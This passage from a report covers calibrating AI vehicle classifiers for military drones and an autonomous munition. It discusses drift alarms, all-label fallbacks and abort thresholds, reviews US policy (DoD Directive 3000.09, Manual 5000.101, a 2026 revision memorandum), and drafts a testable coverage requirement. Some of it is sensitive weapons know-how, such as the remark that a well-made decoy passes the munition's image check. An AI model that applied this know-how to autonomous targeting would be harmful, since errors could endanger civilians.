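After an alarm, the system should list all four labels instead of a smaller set, and a person should identify the vehicles by other means. The unit then collects fresh labels, recalibrates, and restarts the test with a wealth of 1. The first system's analyst can supply 99 new labels in half a day, while the surveillance fleet needs nine days to collect the same number.

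For the munition, the commander has to stop launches until new trials are complete, because nobody can update a munition in flight. The munition would rarely encounter enough vehicles for an onboard martingale to raise an alarm. It can instead test each image and abort if the image looks unlike the trial images. If the limit is the most unusual 1% of trial images, the munition will also abort on about 1% of ordinary images. A good decoy will still pass, because its image resembles the trial images.

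### What US policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It applies most clearly to the munition, which selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it doesn't cover the surveillance drones. It probably doesn't cover the analysts' classifier either, unless the classifier forms part of a weapon.

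For weapons within its scope, the directive imposes several duties that bear on calibration:

- Testing must be realistic and give sufficient confidence that the weapon works against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.
- The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or environment that call for more testing.
- After initial operational testing, further changes to the system must go through appropriate testing.
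- A new senior review is necessary if the algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved.

The weapon must also end an engagement or prompt the operator for input if it can't stay within the commander's intended time, area and other limits. A munition without a data link can only end the engagement.

The directive sets no numerical error rate and does not mention the coverage of prediction sets, but its definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys. The definition also states that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so a munition that always lists four labels would not be an acceptable solution.

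The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more detailed rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It isn't limited to weapons, so it could also cover the classifier and the surveillance drones. Test plans must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, an explanation of how testers will derive other metrics for the mission, and a plan for monitoring the system after fielding. Testers must enable timely detection of data drift and support ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or safer mode. A martingale and an all-labels fallback could help them meet these duties.

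In the manual, "coverage" means how well the data span the expected operating conditions, not how often prediction sets contain the true value. The manual distinguishes training, validation, test and independent test data, but has no separate category for calibration data. Developers would have to set aside another dataset for calibration, because the manual bars them from seeing the independent test data.

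Neither document settles whether each online update to the cut-off is a change that needs new testing. Testing after every outcome would be impractical, so testers could instead approve the update rule, its step size and its limits, and require a new test if anyone alters them.

According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, Pentagon manuals set out what testing must include and guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense published two guidebooks in 2025. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* lists calibrated trust among the areas that developers should test, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* covers systems in which human operators have little or no role.

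The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a yearly review after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The duties above come from the 2023 text, so developers need to check them against any newer version. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, and a coverage requirement could fit naturally among them.

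Some lawmakers worry about the pace of the revision. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version of the directive shortened testing or sped up fielding. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If the final law does the same, the directive could cover the analysts' classifier when commanders use its output to choose targets.

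### A sample requirement

A requirement such as "the classifier shall have 90% coverage" leaves out the population, the period and the source of the labels, so nobody can test it. The surveillance fleet could have the following requirement instead.

1. Guarantee: in any 420 consecutive checks, at most 54 prediction sets may omit the vehicle's true label.
2. Population: the unit draws the checks at random, 12 a day, from all vehicles that the fleet's 40 drones photograph, whatever their prediction sets.
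3. Horizon: the limit applies to every run of 420 checks, or about five weeks, from the first day of operation.
4. Label source: an analyst who has not seen the prediction set labels a close-up from a second drone. An unresolved check counts as a miss unless the set listed all four labels.
5. Fallback: if the test on scores reaches a wealth of 100, every drone lists all four labels and analysts identify the vehicles, until the unit has recalibrated on at least 99 new labels.

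The limit of 54 misses follows from ACI with a step size of 0.05, a cap of 0.1 and a daily update. It holds for any sequence of images, and unresolved checks don't invalidate it, because a set containing all labels still counts as covered. A 55th miss would therefore indicate a fault in the software or the procedure, such as a drone that failed to download the new level.

This requirement alone would allow the fleet to list all four labels every time. CNAS (2025) similarly notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. The buyer should add a limit on set size, such as requiring at least 60% of sets to contain no more than two labels while no alarm is active. It should also limit misses for civilian cars, which would make up only about 21 of the 420 checks if they are 5% of vehicles. If civilian cars have their own cut-off and each checked car's label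 arrives before the next one is checked, the direct rule can guarantee at most six misses among those 21.

The munition would need a different first clause, since nobody can count its misses after launch. The clause could require a 90% probability of coverage for a launch within a stated distance of the trial conditions, and list the terrain, weather and decoys in those trials. Inspectors could test the munition on decoys the developers had not seen, but they would have to do so before the war.
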